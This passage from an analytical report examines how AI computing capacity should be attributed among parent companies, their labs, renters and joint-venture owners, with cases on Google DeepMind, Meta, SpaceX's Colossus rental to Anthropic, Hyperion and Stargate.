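Epoch AI assigns all of this to the lab for simplicity. The total is about 996,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 606,000 to 1.64 million.

Meta has disclosed even less about its split than Alphabet. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. The lab could still have received more than half the chips, because capital spending also pays for things other than AI. For example, if 70% of the spending was on AI and the core business took 51% of the total, that 51% could have consisted of the 30% unrelated to AI and only 21% for AI. The lab would then have the remaining 49% of all spending, which is 70% of the AI spending.

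Outside analysts estimate that Meta's compute is split roughly evenly between the lab and the rest of the company. Some estimated on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Epoch AI fairly describes its own range as "vibe-sy". The range is wide because the evidence is poor, and a more elaborate model wouldn't narrow it.

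### Recommendation systems and advertising

Meta uses thousands of chips to train its recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. These systems are large transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. So an outsider who knew exactly what hardware Meta had bought still couldn't tell how much of it was for language models.

These systems are a major source of profit. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year. Meta (2025) told investors that its core business could profitably use much more compute than it was getting. The lab therefore competes for chips with the core business, which pays for them.

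At Google, DeepMind's work and the core business overlap within the same product. Epoch AI counts the chips behind AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries in Google Search, as DeepMind compute and tries to exclude advertising systems. But Alphabet says Gemini also helps match advertisements to searches and writes material for advertisers. One could assign the chips used for this to DeepMind because they run its model, or to the core business because they support advertising. Research is also hard to assign, since one DeepMind project may improve both Gemini and a recommendation system. Epoch AI says it has no general definition of frontier AI use and doesn't know how much DeepMind supports the rest of Google.

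Which chips to count depends on the purpose of the count. A study of spending on frontier AI should exclude the chips Meta uses to rank videos, but a regulator asking how large a model Meta could train next year has some reason to include them.

### Three answers for each company

The table compares the whole parent, the lab, and frontier training alone.

| Count | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All the parent's chips, end of 2025 | 4.98 million H100e owned, 3.42 million running | 2.31 million H100e owned, 1.72 million running |
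| The lab's estimated share, end of 2025 | 1.58 million H100e | 996,000 H100e |
| Chips used in frontier training | Perhaps 100,000 H100e on average | 32,000 H100s in the largest run disclosed in 2025 |

The training figure for Google is only illustrative. DeepMind may have had about a million H100e for research and development, and the figure is a tenth of that, the share that OpenAI used for final training runs in 2024. DeepMind may well divide its compute differently.

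Meta's figure has better support. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. It had used 16,000 for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 for frontier training. Behemoth's 32,000 chips were about 6% of the fleet Meta had running at the end of 2024, and would be under 2% a year later.

How the labs compare with OpenAI, which had about 1.74 million H100e, depends on which chips are counted. If all of the parent companies' running chips count, Meta had about as much compute as OpenAI and Google had twice as much. If only the labs' shares count, DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI, and Meta's lab much less.

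The choice of count doesn't affect whether either company can cross a legal threshold on training compute. At 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 32,000 H100s perform 10^26 FLOP in about 52 days. The wider counts matter for a limit on capacity, or for judging how quickly a company could catch up with its rivals.

### How quickly chips move inside a company

In a conference transcript published by Alphabet (2026), Alphabet executive Ashkenazi said the company tracks its investments "on a very frequent basis" to see whether it should reallocate. She said Google can move capacity "to where it's needed" more easily because it mostly uses TPUs internally, and she called that fungibility incredibly important. She didn't say how many chips Alphabet moves or how long it takes.

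The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the cloud business, the search business and DeepMind competing for the same chips. Andrew Dai, a former DeepMind researcher, recalled that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Google will evidently take chips from other work when a frontier model needs them. But in this case it took them from researchers, who don't have contracts or bring in revenue as cloud customers do, so it doesn't follow that Google would take chips from those customers too.

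Small amounts of compute can move within hours. Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, gave its researchers credits to spend on chips at prices that rose and fell with demand. Some researchers used their colleagues' credits overnight while those colleagues slept. There is no comparable evidence about how long Google would need to move a million chips. A large training run also needs chips that are connected to one another, unlike chips scattered across many data centres.

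The Star also reports evidence that Alphabet, not DeepMind, decides how much computing power the lab gets. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that company leaders focus on giving DeepMind what it needs to build leading models. Anna Goldie said that after leaving DeepMind to found a company, she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me" for computing power. Alphabet therefore controls the compute that DeepMind uses.

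At Meta, chips could also move away from the lab. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta would use the extra compute for its core business. Meta could also sell the extra compute. In May 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta hadn't sold capacity because it expected to use it, but could if it had built too much, according to Patria.cz's *Meta plánuje prodej přebytečného výpočetního výkonu. Akcie rostou o 6 %*. The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* reports that by July Meta was planning a business to sell access to models and possibly raw computing capacity. Dina's *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he confirmed Meta was exploring the idea.

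### Counting what a parent could reassign

A regulator could count only the chips a lab has, or all the chips its parent could give it. The argument for the larger count is that the parent can change the smaller one. Unlike Microsoft with OpenAI, Alphabet can decide what Google DeepMind trains as well as how much compute it gets. If a law capped only the compute a lab actually has, its parent could move chips to advertising on the reporting date and return them the next day.

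The total for all the chips Google owns is also easier to check than DeepMind's share. The top of Epoch AI's interval is about 1.4 times the bottom for the total, and 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind's share. A regulator without access to internal records would have to rely on guesses to enforce a rule that counted only the lab's share.

But a parent can't freely reassign chips it has promised to someone else. Google Cloud's backlog, meaning contracted work not yet booked as revenue, stood at $240 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had reached $561 billion, according to La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google, l'action dévisse*. Not all of this is AI compute, since Google Cloud also sells software and other services. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google has sold enormous amounts of compute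 to DeepMind's competitors on long contracts and has no hope of getting it back for DeepMind. They think Meta and SpaceX have kept the option to reclaim what they sell. Their article is a polemic against Google's management, but the size of the backlog supports their basic point.

Counting all of a parent company's compute would also produce odd results. The TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google would count towards both Anthropic, which uses them, and Google, which might one day take them back. Amazon and Microsoft would rank among the largest frontier developers because of their cloud businesses, although their own labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

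Chips that run a parent company's own products are harder to classify. Taking them from search or advertising would cost Google money, perhaps a great deal, but no customer's contract prevents it. Google might accept that cost if it thought its future depended on a better model, and in 2023 its leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of the search business. It therefore makes sense to treat these chips as reassignable and to exclude chips on which outside customers have a firm claim.

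Epoch AI's median estimates show roughly what totals such a rule would produce. Google had 3.42 million H100e in operation, and outside customers had about 65% of the half that went to its cloud business, or 1.1 million. Subtracting their share leaves 2.3 million, nearly 50% more than DeepMind's estimated share. Meta had no outside customers, so its total would include all its operating chips plus those it rented, about 1.8 million H100e, or 80% more than its lab's share.

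This rule would need a time limit, because some cloud contracts last for years and others can end soon. Ninety days would be a reasonable limit because it is about the length of a large training run, and a chip that becomes free only next year can't contribute to a run starting now. The companies would have to report the contract terms, which outsiders can't see.

The totals would also need frequent updates. Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 to $205 billion in 2026, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), compared with $91 billion in 2025. Meta expects to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double its 2025 spending, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. Ownership is also becoming a less complete guide to the compute each company controls. A joint venture will own Meta's planned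 Hyperion data centre, and Google has begun renting capacity from outside suppliers to serve its cloud customers.

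## Anthropic and SpaceX: one owner's data centre used by rival developers

Alphabet can move chips from advertising to DeepMind because it owns both businesses. SpaceX also owns a large fleet of chips and an AI lab, but since May 2026 it has rented a growing part of that fleet to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's Grok. The contracts run into 2029, but either company can end them early, so control of the chips depends on the exit terms as well as on who is using them.

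### How Anthropic came to use Colossus

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built Colossus 1 inside an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had its first 100,000 Nvidia chips running in September 2024. By the end of 2025 the site held 200,000 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI counts these as about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2, a second campus near Memphis, opened with 110,000 Blackwell chips around October 2025 and had doubled by April 2026.

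In early 2026, xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in a deal that valued the two at $1.25 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. The lab became SpaceXAI and kept using the same chips, so the merger changed only the owner's name in a compute count.

The rental had a much larger effect. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, and two weeks later it extended the deal to part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June before listing its shares, puts the rented capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months.

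SpaceX may have rented Colossus 1 to a rival because it couldn't make full use of the site itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* surely overstates the problem when it says the site couldn't be used to train Grok, since the same article calls it Grok's original cluster. More likely, SpaceX couldn't easily combine the site with newer chips for a bigger training run.

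Inference is less demanding in this respect, because many separate groups of chips can serve a chatbot's users. Anthropic said the new capacity would go to Claude's paying subscribers, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. So although the rental takes 276,000 H100e from SpaceXAI, it probably reduces SpaceXAI's capacity to train its next model by much less than that.

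### Who can take the chips back

The exit terms have changed several times. Under the terms in SpaceX's first public prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either party could leave on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period. The June version added an initial three months during which neither party could give notice. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October for its stock-market listing, describes a larger deal with a later exit. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

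| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody leaves early | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Musk called the original deal a 180-day lease, which fits the June prospectus if his 180 days include the notice period. According to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term and had told Anthropic it "might need it back at some point" if compute became scarce. He also promised a reasonable off-ramp.

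For now, Anthropic seems to control how the chips are used. Under the agreements, it keeps the rights to its models and data, and SpaceX's summary of the terms lists no right for SpaceX to approve, inspect or restrict what Anthropic runs. SpaceX didn't file the contracts, so they may contain limits that outsiders can't see. On the published terms, Anthropic looks like the customer in the accounting example who decides what its rented server does. The comparison is clearest for Colossus 1, because Anthropic takes the whole site. For Colossus 2, the comparison would depend on whether SpaceX can substitute other chips.

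SpaceX has kept the power to decide who uses the chips next. Its prospectus says the arrangement still lets it reallocate the capacity to its own projects, but the only route given in the summary is the termination clause, so SpaceX apparently cannot take chips back overnight. In a June letter to the US securities regulator, which Cape Fear Advisors quote, SpaceX's lawyers said it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. They had a reason to stress this, because a company must generally file contracts on which its business substantially depends. But the claim is consistent with both the termination clause and Musk's remarks.

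If SpaceX gave notice just as Anthropic started a large training run, Anthropic could probably finish it within the 90-day notice period but couldn't count on having the same chips for another. It makes sense to assign the current run to Anthropic and treat control of later runs as shared, since either company can end the rental.

The rule suggested for Google and Meta, which counts whatever a company could reassign within 90 days, gives an unstable answer here. In early December 2026, SpaceX cannot recover any of the chips before April 2027, so the rule excludes them from SpaceX's total. Once the first agreement's minimum period ends in January, SpaceX could recover that agreement's chips in exactly 90 days, so the rule would include them even if nobody had given notice. With an 89-day limit, those chips would be excluded until someone gave notice. Since SpaceX's cloud contracts typically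 have a 90-day notice period, a regulator should choose a limit that is clearly longer or shorter.

The exit clause also gives SpaceX some influence over Anthropic. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, and that Anthropic must pay for them even if it leaves capacity idle. SpaceX can therefore withdraw its chips much more easily than the other three. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX agreements could end before the replacement capacity arrives.

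This hold is weaker than the one Microsoft had as OpenAI's exclusive supplier, and SpaceX also has a lot to lose. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November, an unconfirmed account of an Anthropic meeting suggested that the rental would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae wrote on 17 November that it knew of no cancellation notice.

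### One contract and two developers' totals

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI. The second figure excludes only Colossus 1. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may also be using part of Colossus 2. The prospectus makes it possible to estimate how much.

Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, so 95,000 of the 325,000 rented chips must be in Colossus 2. Anthropic said it was expanding there on GB200s, each of which counts as 2.53 H100e:

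95,000 × 2.53 ≈ 240,000 H100e

That brings the rental to about 516,000 H100e. The table keeps the fleet at its mid-2026 size because SpaceX was also adding chips, which would hide the effect of the contract.

| Million H100e in Colossus 1 and 2 | No rental | Colossus 1 rented | All 325,000 chips rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, as owner | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| SpaceXAI, as user | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
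| Anthropic, as user | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and gained roughly 200,000 more from one Amazon campus over the next six months. Ignoring any gains from other suppliers, Anthropic would have had about as much compute as SpaceXAI without the rental. The rental moved no chips, but it left Anthropic with about twice as much as SpaceXAI, 1.9 million H100e against 0.9 million.

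As with Google and Meta, the change matters for a cap on capacity but not for a threshold on training compute, because both companies can easily cross that threshold. If the cap applied to whoever uses the chips, SpaceX could get under it by leasing its chips to another company, then take them back a few months later.

A table of data centre users also needs to show when each user had access. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres gives SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, including in the rows for September 2024 and February 2025. Those dates are when the site reached a given size, but the user listed is evidently the current one. A reader could wrongly conclude from the September 2024 row that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 about twenty months before it signed the contract.

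The rental also shows how estimates based on spending can be wrong. At $1.25 billion a month, 516,000 H100e cost about $3.30 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis's survey implied for August 2025. An analyst who applied the older prices to Anthropic's payments would estimate 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e. Part of the price difference may be a premium for a short commitment, and part may be a general rise in prices.

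The same problem affects the October expansion, because the capacity Anthropic will get for $3.1 billion a month isn't public. At the June price it would be about 1.3 million H100e. SpaceX's fleet has also grown. State of AI's *Compute Index* cites a 25 September post by Musk that put Colossus 2 at 550,000 chips. Together with Colossus 1, that is nearly 1.7 million H100e, and Musk had announced another 440,000 chips. Anthropic could easily become the largest user of SpaceX's chips, ahead of SpaceX's own lab, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it has.

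### Google and Reflection AI

SpaceX found two more tenants in June. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The deal covers 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be Blackwells totalling around 280,000 H100e. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029. At the prices Anthropic and Google agreed to in the same few weeks, $150 million a month would rent about 45,000 to 60,000 H100e.

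If all three rentals came out of the mid-2026 fleet, SpaceXAI would keep about 550,000 H100e, less than the 635,000 it had at the end of 2025. SpaceX's lab can grow while SpaceX rents compute to others only because SpaceX is adding new chips.

It is unclear whether the two smaller rentals started on time. The $6.3 billion reported for Reflection AI equals 42 monthly payments, which implies a start in July 2026. State of AI lists Google and Reflection AI as renters, but a signed contract would be enough to be listed. SpaceX's third-quarter results end just before Google's start date, so they can't show whether its rental began. A count by user for late 2026 should mark both rentals as contracted until there is evidence that the chips are running. The evidence that Anthropic's rental is running is stronger, because the payments attributed to it averaged about $1.7 billion a month in the third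 quarter.

Google may not be the final user of the chips it rents from SpaceX. It has begun renting outside capacity to serve its cloud customers, so it could pass the chips on to another developer, and then neither SpaceX nor Google would be doing the training. It would be a mistake to add 280,000 H100e to DeepMind's total based on the contract alone.

### SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX's relationship with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, began in a similar way. In April 2026 the two signed an agreement under which SpaceX would supply chips and their teams would work together to improve models, including Grok, and possibly develop new ones. SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and would owe $10 billion in fees if it dropped the option. It later signed a merger agreement to buy Cursor.

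Epoch AI reports that the two teams now develop models together and says it will probably group their compute. This seems right, because SpaceX can direct both teams and move chips between them. Counting their compute separately would also mean deciding which team was using a chip that was training a joint model.

Training in the months before the purchase is harder to count. Suppose SpaceXAI had trained a base model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP and Cursor had then trained it further with another 0.8×10^26. The method Erben and colleagues recommend would give 1.6×10^26 for the finished model, since all of that compute changed its parameters. But each company did only half of the training, so a rule that counted each company's work separately would put neither above 10^26. After the purchase, a count for the whole group would give 1.6×10^26 for the same model made by the same people.

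Anthropic uses far more of SpaceX's capacity than Reflection AI does, and perhaps more than Cursor. That does not justify adding Anthropic's models to SpaceX's total, because Anthropic develops them alone and keeps them. But SpaceX owns Cursor and develops models with it. Legal tests that group companies by ownership would treat the two cases differently simply because SpaceX owns Cursor.

### Estimating Anthropic's fleet

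Outsiders know much less about Anthropic's chips than about SpaceX's. Epoch AI's 90% interval for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 is relatively narrow, from 587,000 to 787,000 H100e, because nearly all of SpaceXAI's chips were in two campuses that SpaceX has described in detail. The interval for Anthropic is wider, from 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e, with a median of 1.19 million.

The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9 GW. OpenAI had an interest in showing investors a large lead, so the Anthropic figure could be too low. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

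Anthropic's fleet is also more varied than OpenAI's. It rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than the other two combined. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used 52% of the power:

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The calculation uses 754 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2 and 977 for the other chips. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%, while moving from the low end to the high end of the range for total power nearly doubles it.

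Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic, provides some physical evidence. Epoch AI estimates that its Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst also assigns that site to Anthropic, though it is less certain that Anthropic is its only user.

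The two campuses suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone. Since it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, a total far below a million is unlikely. The campus estimates can't confirm the 1.19 million figure, because nobody has a similar estimate for the rest of the fleet. The formula above implies about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2, which is within the campus range, but this match isn't an independent check because Epoch AI chose the 52% share partly by looking at Rainier.

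Anthropic's spending suggests a lower compute total. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the estimates give it 68% as many H100e. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because Anthropic's growth came late in the year, because its TPUs and Trainium chips were cheaper, or because the companies' accounts differ. All of these are plausible, but the power and spending methods gave closely matching totals for OpenAI and not for Anthropic, so Anthropic's total deserves less confidence.

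Anthropic owns neither Rainier, in Indiana, nor Colossus, in Memphis, but its access to Rainier is probably more secure. Amazon built the Rainier campus for Anthropic, and Anthropic's contracts with Amazon are mostly non-cancellable, whereas SpaceX could end the Colossus rental within months. A count by user still gives an H100e the same weight at either site.

### Claude sold through other companies' clouds

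Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own clouds, and Anthropic records their share of the revenue as an expense. Because Anthropic pays for the computing and records the full sale as its own revenue, Epoch AI counts the chips that serve these clouds' Claude customers as Anthropic's.

The number of these chips has to be estimated from Anthropic's payments to its cloud partners. Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. It is also said to give them about half its gross margin on sales made through them, where gross margin is the revenue left after the cost of providing the service. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20% to 40% of the revenue, and total sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since most of Anthropic's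 compute spending went on research and training, Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about 10% of the fleet.

That is near the bottom of the range. At $1.8 billion, the share of the fleet would be closer to 18%. The share has probably grown since. OpenAI argued that its accounting method would have cut $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026, which suggests that cloud partners then accounted for more than a quarter of sales.

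With the 10% figure, the comparison with OpenAI looks like this:

| Chips that cloud partners use to sell the models | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted for Anthropic only, as Epoch AI does | 1.19 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 68% |
| Counted for neither | 1.07 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 62% |
| Counted for both, using the high estimate for OpenAI | 1.19 million H100e | 2.18 million H100e | 55% |

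It is best to count these chips for neither company when estimating what each could train, because Anthropic may pay for a chip used to serve Amazon's customers without being able to move it to research.

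## Stargate and Hyperion: data centres owned by joint ventures

SpaceX owns both the data centre and the chips at Colossus 1. Newer sites often have several owners, with investment funds holding the buildings and a technology company supplying the chips. Two of the best-known examples are Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana and the OpenAI sites called Stargate. Each is connected with a joint venture, but Hyperion's venture owns buildings and probably no chips, and the Stargate venture apparently owns no data centres.

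### Who owns what at Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a venture to build and own Hyperion. The funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%, according to Meta (2025). Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture. Meta manages the construction and the property, and it will lease every building on the campus.

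The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. Meta didn't mention chips in its announcement, and the budget is far too small to include them. The original plan was for just over 2 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Meta and the investment firm BlackRock expect to spend about the same, $14 billion, on 1 GW of buildings and infrastructure for a similar venture in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). Chips cost much more. In June 2026, investors financed the purchase of about 1 GW of Google's TPUs for $35 billion, so 2 GW of chips might cost $70 billion.

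The chips at Hyperion will almost certainly belong to Meta, or to another company that rents them to Meta. Epoch AI gives Hyperion as an example of a site where several parties may own the compute, but judging by the published budget, the shared ownership seems to cover only the buildings.

The leases start in 2029 and initially last four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Meta puts the rent for the initial terms at about $12.3 billion. According to Bisnow, leases on data centres this large usually last at least ten years. To make the short commitment acceptable to lenders, Meta gave the venture a guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the property is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference. The agreed amounts total about $28 billion at first and decline over time.

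The venture's debt will last much longer than the first leases. *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the venture's bonds mature in about 24 years. Meta's leases would also end around then, in 2049, if it renewed every time. Lenders are evidently counting on Meta to stay, on the guarantee, or on another tenant.

Meta's right to use Hyperion is much more secure than Anthropic's right to use Colossus. SpaceX can end the Colossus rental on 90 days' notice once the minimum period is over, but under the published Hyperion terms only Meta can choose to leave. A compute forecast can reasonably assign the site to Meta into the early 2030s, after which Meta can choose whether to keep it.

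In July 2026 Meta more than doubled the campus's planned capacity to 5 GW and raised its investment to over $50 billion, according to CNA's *Meta expands Louisiana data center to 5 gigawatts, investment crosses $50 billion*. It is unclear whether the venture with Blue Owl will own the additional buildings. If Meta owns them outright, a campus with one user will have two ownership structures. The El Paso venture, which Meta announced two weeks later, has the same 80/20 split and four-year leases as Hyperion, with a guarantee of about $13 billion.

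### Why the venture is not on Meta's balance sheet

US accounting rules require a company to consolidate any business it controls, which means adding that business's assets and debts to its own. Voting rights usually determine control. If they are a poor guide, accountants call the business a variable interest entity and apply a two-part test, which *Beyond the hype*, by deepquarry and McKenna, sets out. A company must consolidate the entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the entity.

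Meta clearly seems to meet the second condition, because it owns a fifth of the venture and has guaranteed much of the property's value. Meta puts its maximum loss, including rent and future contributions, at $45.99 billion, far more than the campus will cost to build.

Meta's case for not consolidating the venture therefore depends on power. Meta argues that the most important activity is remarketing the campus, which means finding later tenants or selling buildings, and that it doesn't have the power to direct that activity.

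This judgment is debatable. Remarketing happens only if Meta leaves, and Meta decides whether to renew. Meta also manages the construction and the property. But a four-year lease is short compared with the life of the buildings, so a large share of the venture's value could depend on who uses the campus next. Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal found some of Meta's assumptions implausible, given how closely the campus fits Meta's needs. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning an especially difficult part of the audit. Deepquarry and McKenna warn against reading that label as an accusation.

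Who is right hardly matters for a compute count, because the argument is about who would choose the next tenant, which does not affect what Meta trains while it occupies the site. If EY had insisted on consolidation, Meta would have reported billions more in debt but would still have been the only user.

The test for leases is more useful. Under US rules, as under the IFRS Foundation's, it depends on who gets nearly all the benefits of using a particular asset and who directs its use. Hyperion's leases cover particular buildings, Meta gets all of them, and the published terms don't restrict what Meta may install or run there. So Meta will control the use of the buildings even though, on its own analysis, it doesn't control the company that owns them.

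When the leases start, Meta will have to record in its accounts a right to use the buildings and a debt for the rent. But if it assumes it will stay only four years, those entries will reflect four years of rent rather than the full cost of the campus.

Credit analysts already look beyond the balance sheet. According to etailment's *Tech-Konzerne* (2026), the rating agency S&P Global compares the amount a company has guaranteed with what the property would fetch in a forced sale, and adds any shortfall to the company's debt. Someone counting compute can similarly read the lease instead of the list of subsidiaries.

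### Stargate the venture and Stargate the sites

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a venture with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. More than a year later, the venture had hired no staff and wasn't actively developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which relays reporting by The Information. The partners had argued over responsibilities and structure.

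OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres but couldn't borrow on good terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* explains that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI therefore made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank, and the Stargate name now covers sites with quite different owners. The four announced partners hold shares in a company that apparently owns none of the compute at these sites, so it would be a mistake to divide the compute according to those shares.

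The table gives the arrangements at three of the main sites. SB Energy is a SoftBank company that develops data centres and power plants.

| Site | Land and buildings | Chips | Right to use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Land from the developer Lancium; buildings belong to a venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | Oracle leases the buildings; OpenAI uses the chips | At least six of eight buildings running |
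| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Owner unclear | OpenAI, on a long lease | Construction began in October 2025 |
| Southern Ohio | SB Energy | Owner unclear | OpenAI, on a 20-year lease | First 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

Abilene is the only one of the three with a large amount of compute in operation. It has a $15 billion joint venture, described in RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas*, but that venture was formed to develop the buildings. Oracle has leased the site for 15 years, and according to a 2025 press report quoted by Siegler, the Stargate company itself had not invested in it.

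Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 1.02 million H100e on 1 November 2026, drawing 824 MW. This assumes that the last two buildings were running by then, which Epoch AI inferred from how long an earlier building took. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI counts as 764,000 H100e. The 764,000 figure is safer to use until Oracle confirms the other two buildings.

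Oracle and OpenAI haven't published their contract, so it's unclear whether OpenAI leases particular chips or buys a computing service. Under the lease test, the answer depends partly on whether Oracle can substitute other chips. Oracle's statement that it has "delivered" whole buildings to its customer suggests that the chips are reserved for OpenAI. The distinction matters little in a count by user, because OpenAI chooses the workloads either way.

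A site's name can also be misleading. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took two new Crusoe buildings next to the existing campus. Anyone who attributed all the electricity going to Crusoe's Abilene buildings to OpenAI would eventually count Microsoft's chips too.

Oracle will also own the chips at a much larger site in New Mexico that OpenAI will use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100e there by the end of 2028, nearly three times what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. A count by owner would credit all of the New Mexico compute to Oracle.

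### SoftBank's sites and Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI wanted the Milam County campus to be the first data centre it owned, but SoftBank also wanted to own it. They agreed in January 2026 that SB Energy would build and own the campus and OpenAI would control the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected. This gives OpenAI more influence than an ordinary tenant has. The connections between chips largely determine whether a site can handle a single big training run or is better suited to many smaller jobs.

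The Ohio campus is much bigger. OpenAI announced the lease in August 2026 and expects construction to continue until 2032, with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure to support the site. SB Energy will own and operate the campus. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia has guaranteed part of the project and will reportedly pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell at a loss. In return, the campus is to use only Nvidia hardware for 20 years, according to etailment.

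Nvidia therefore has some power over the site, although it neither owns nor uses it. It can keep out a rival's chips, but nothing in the reported terms lets it decide what OpenAI trains. Nvidia could also lose a very large amount of money, so financial risk is a poor guide to whose compute this is.

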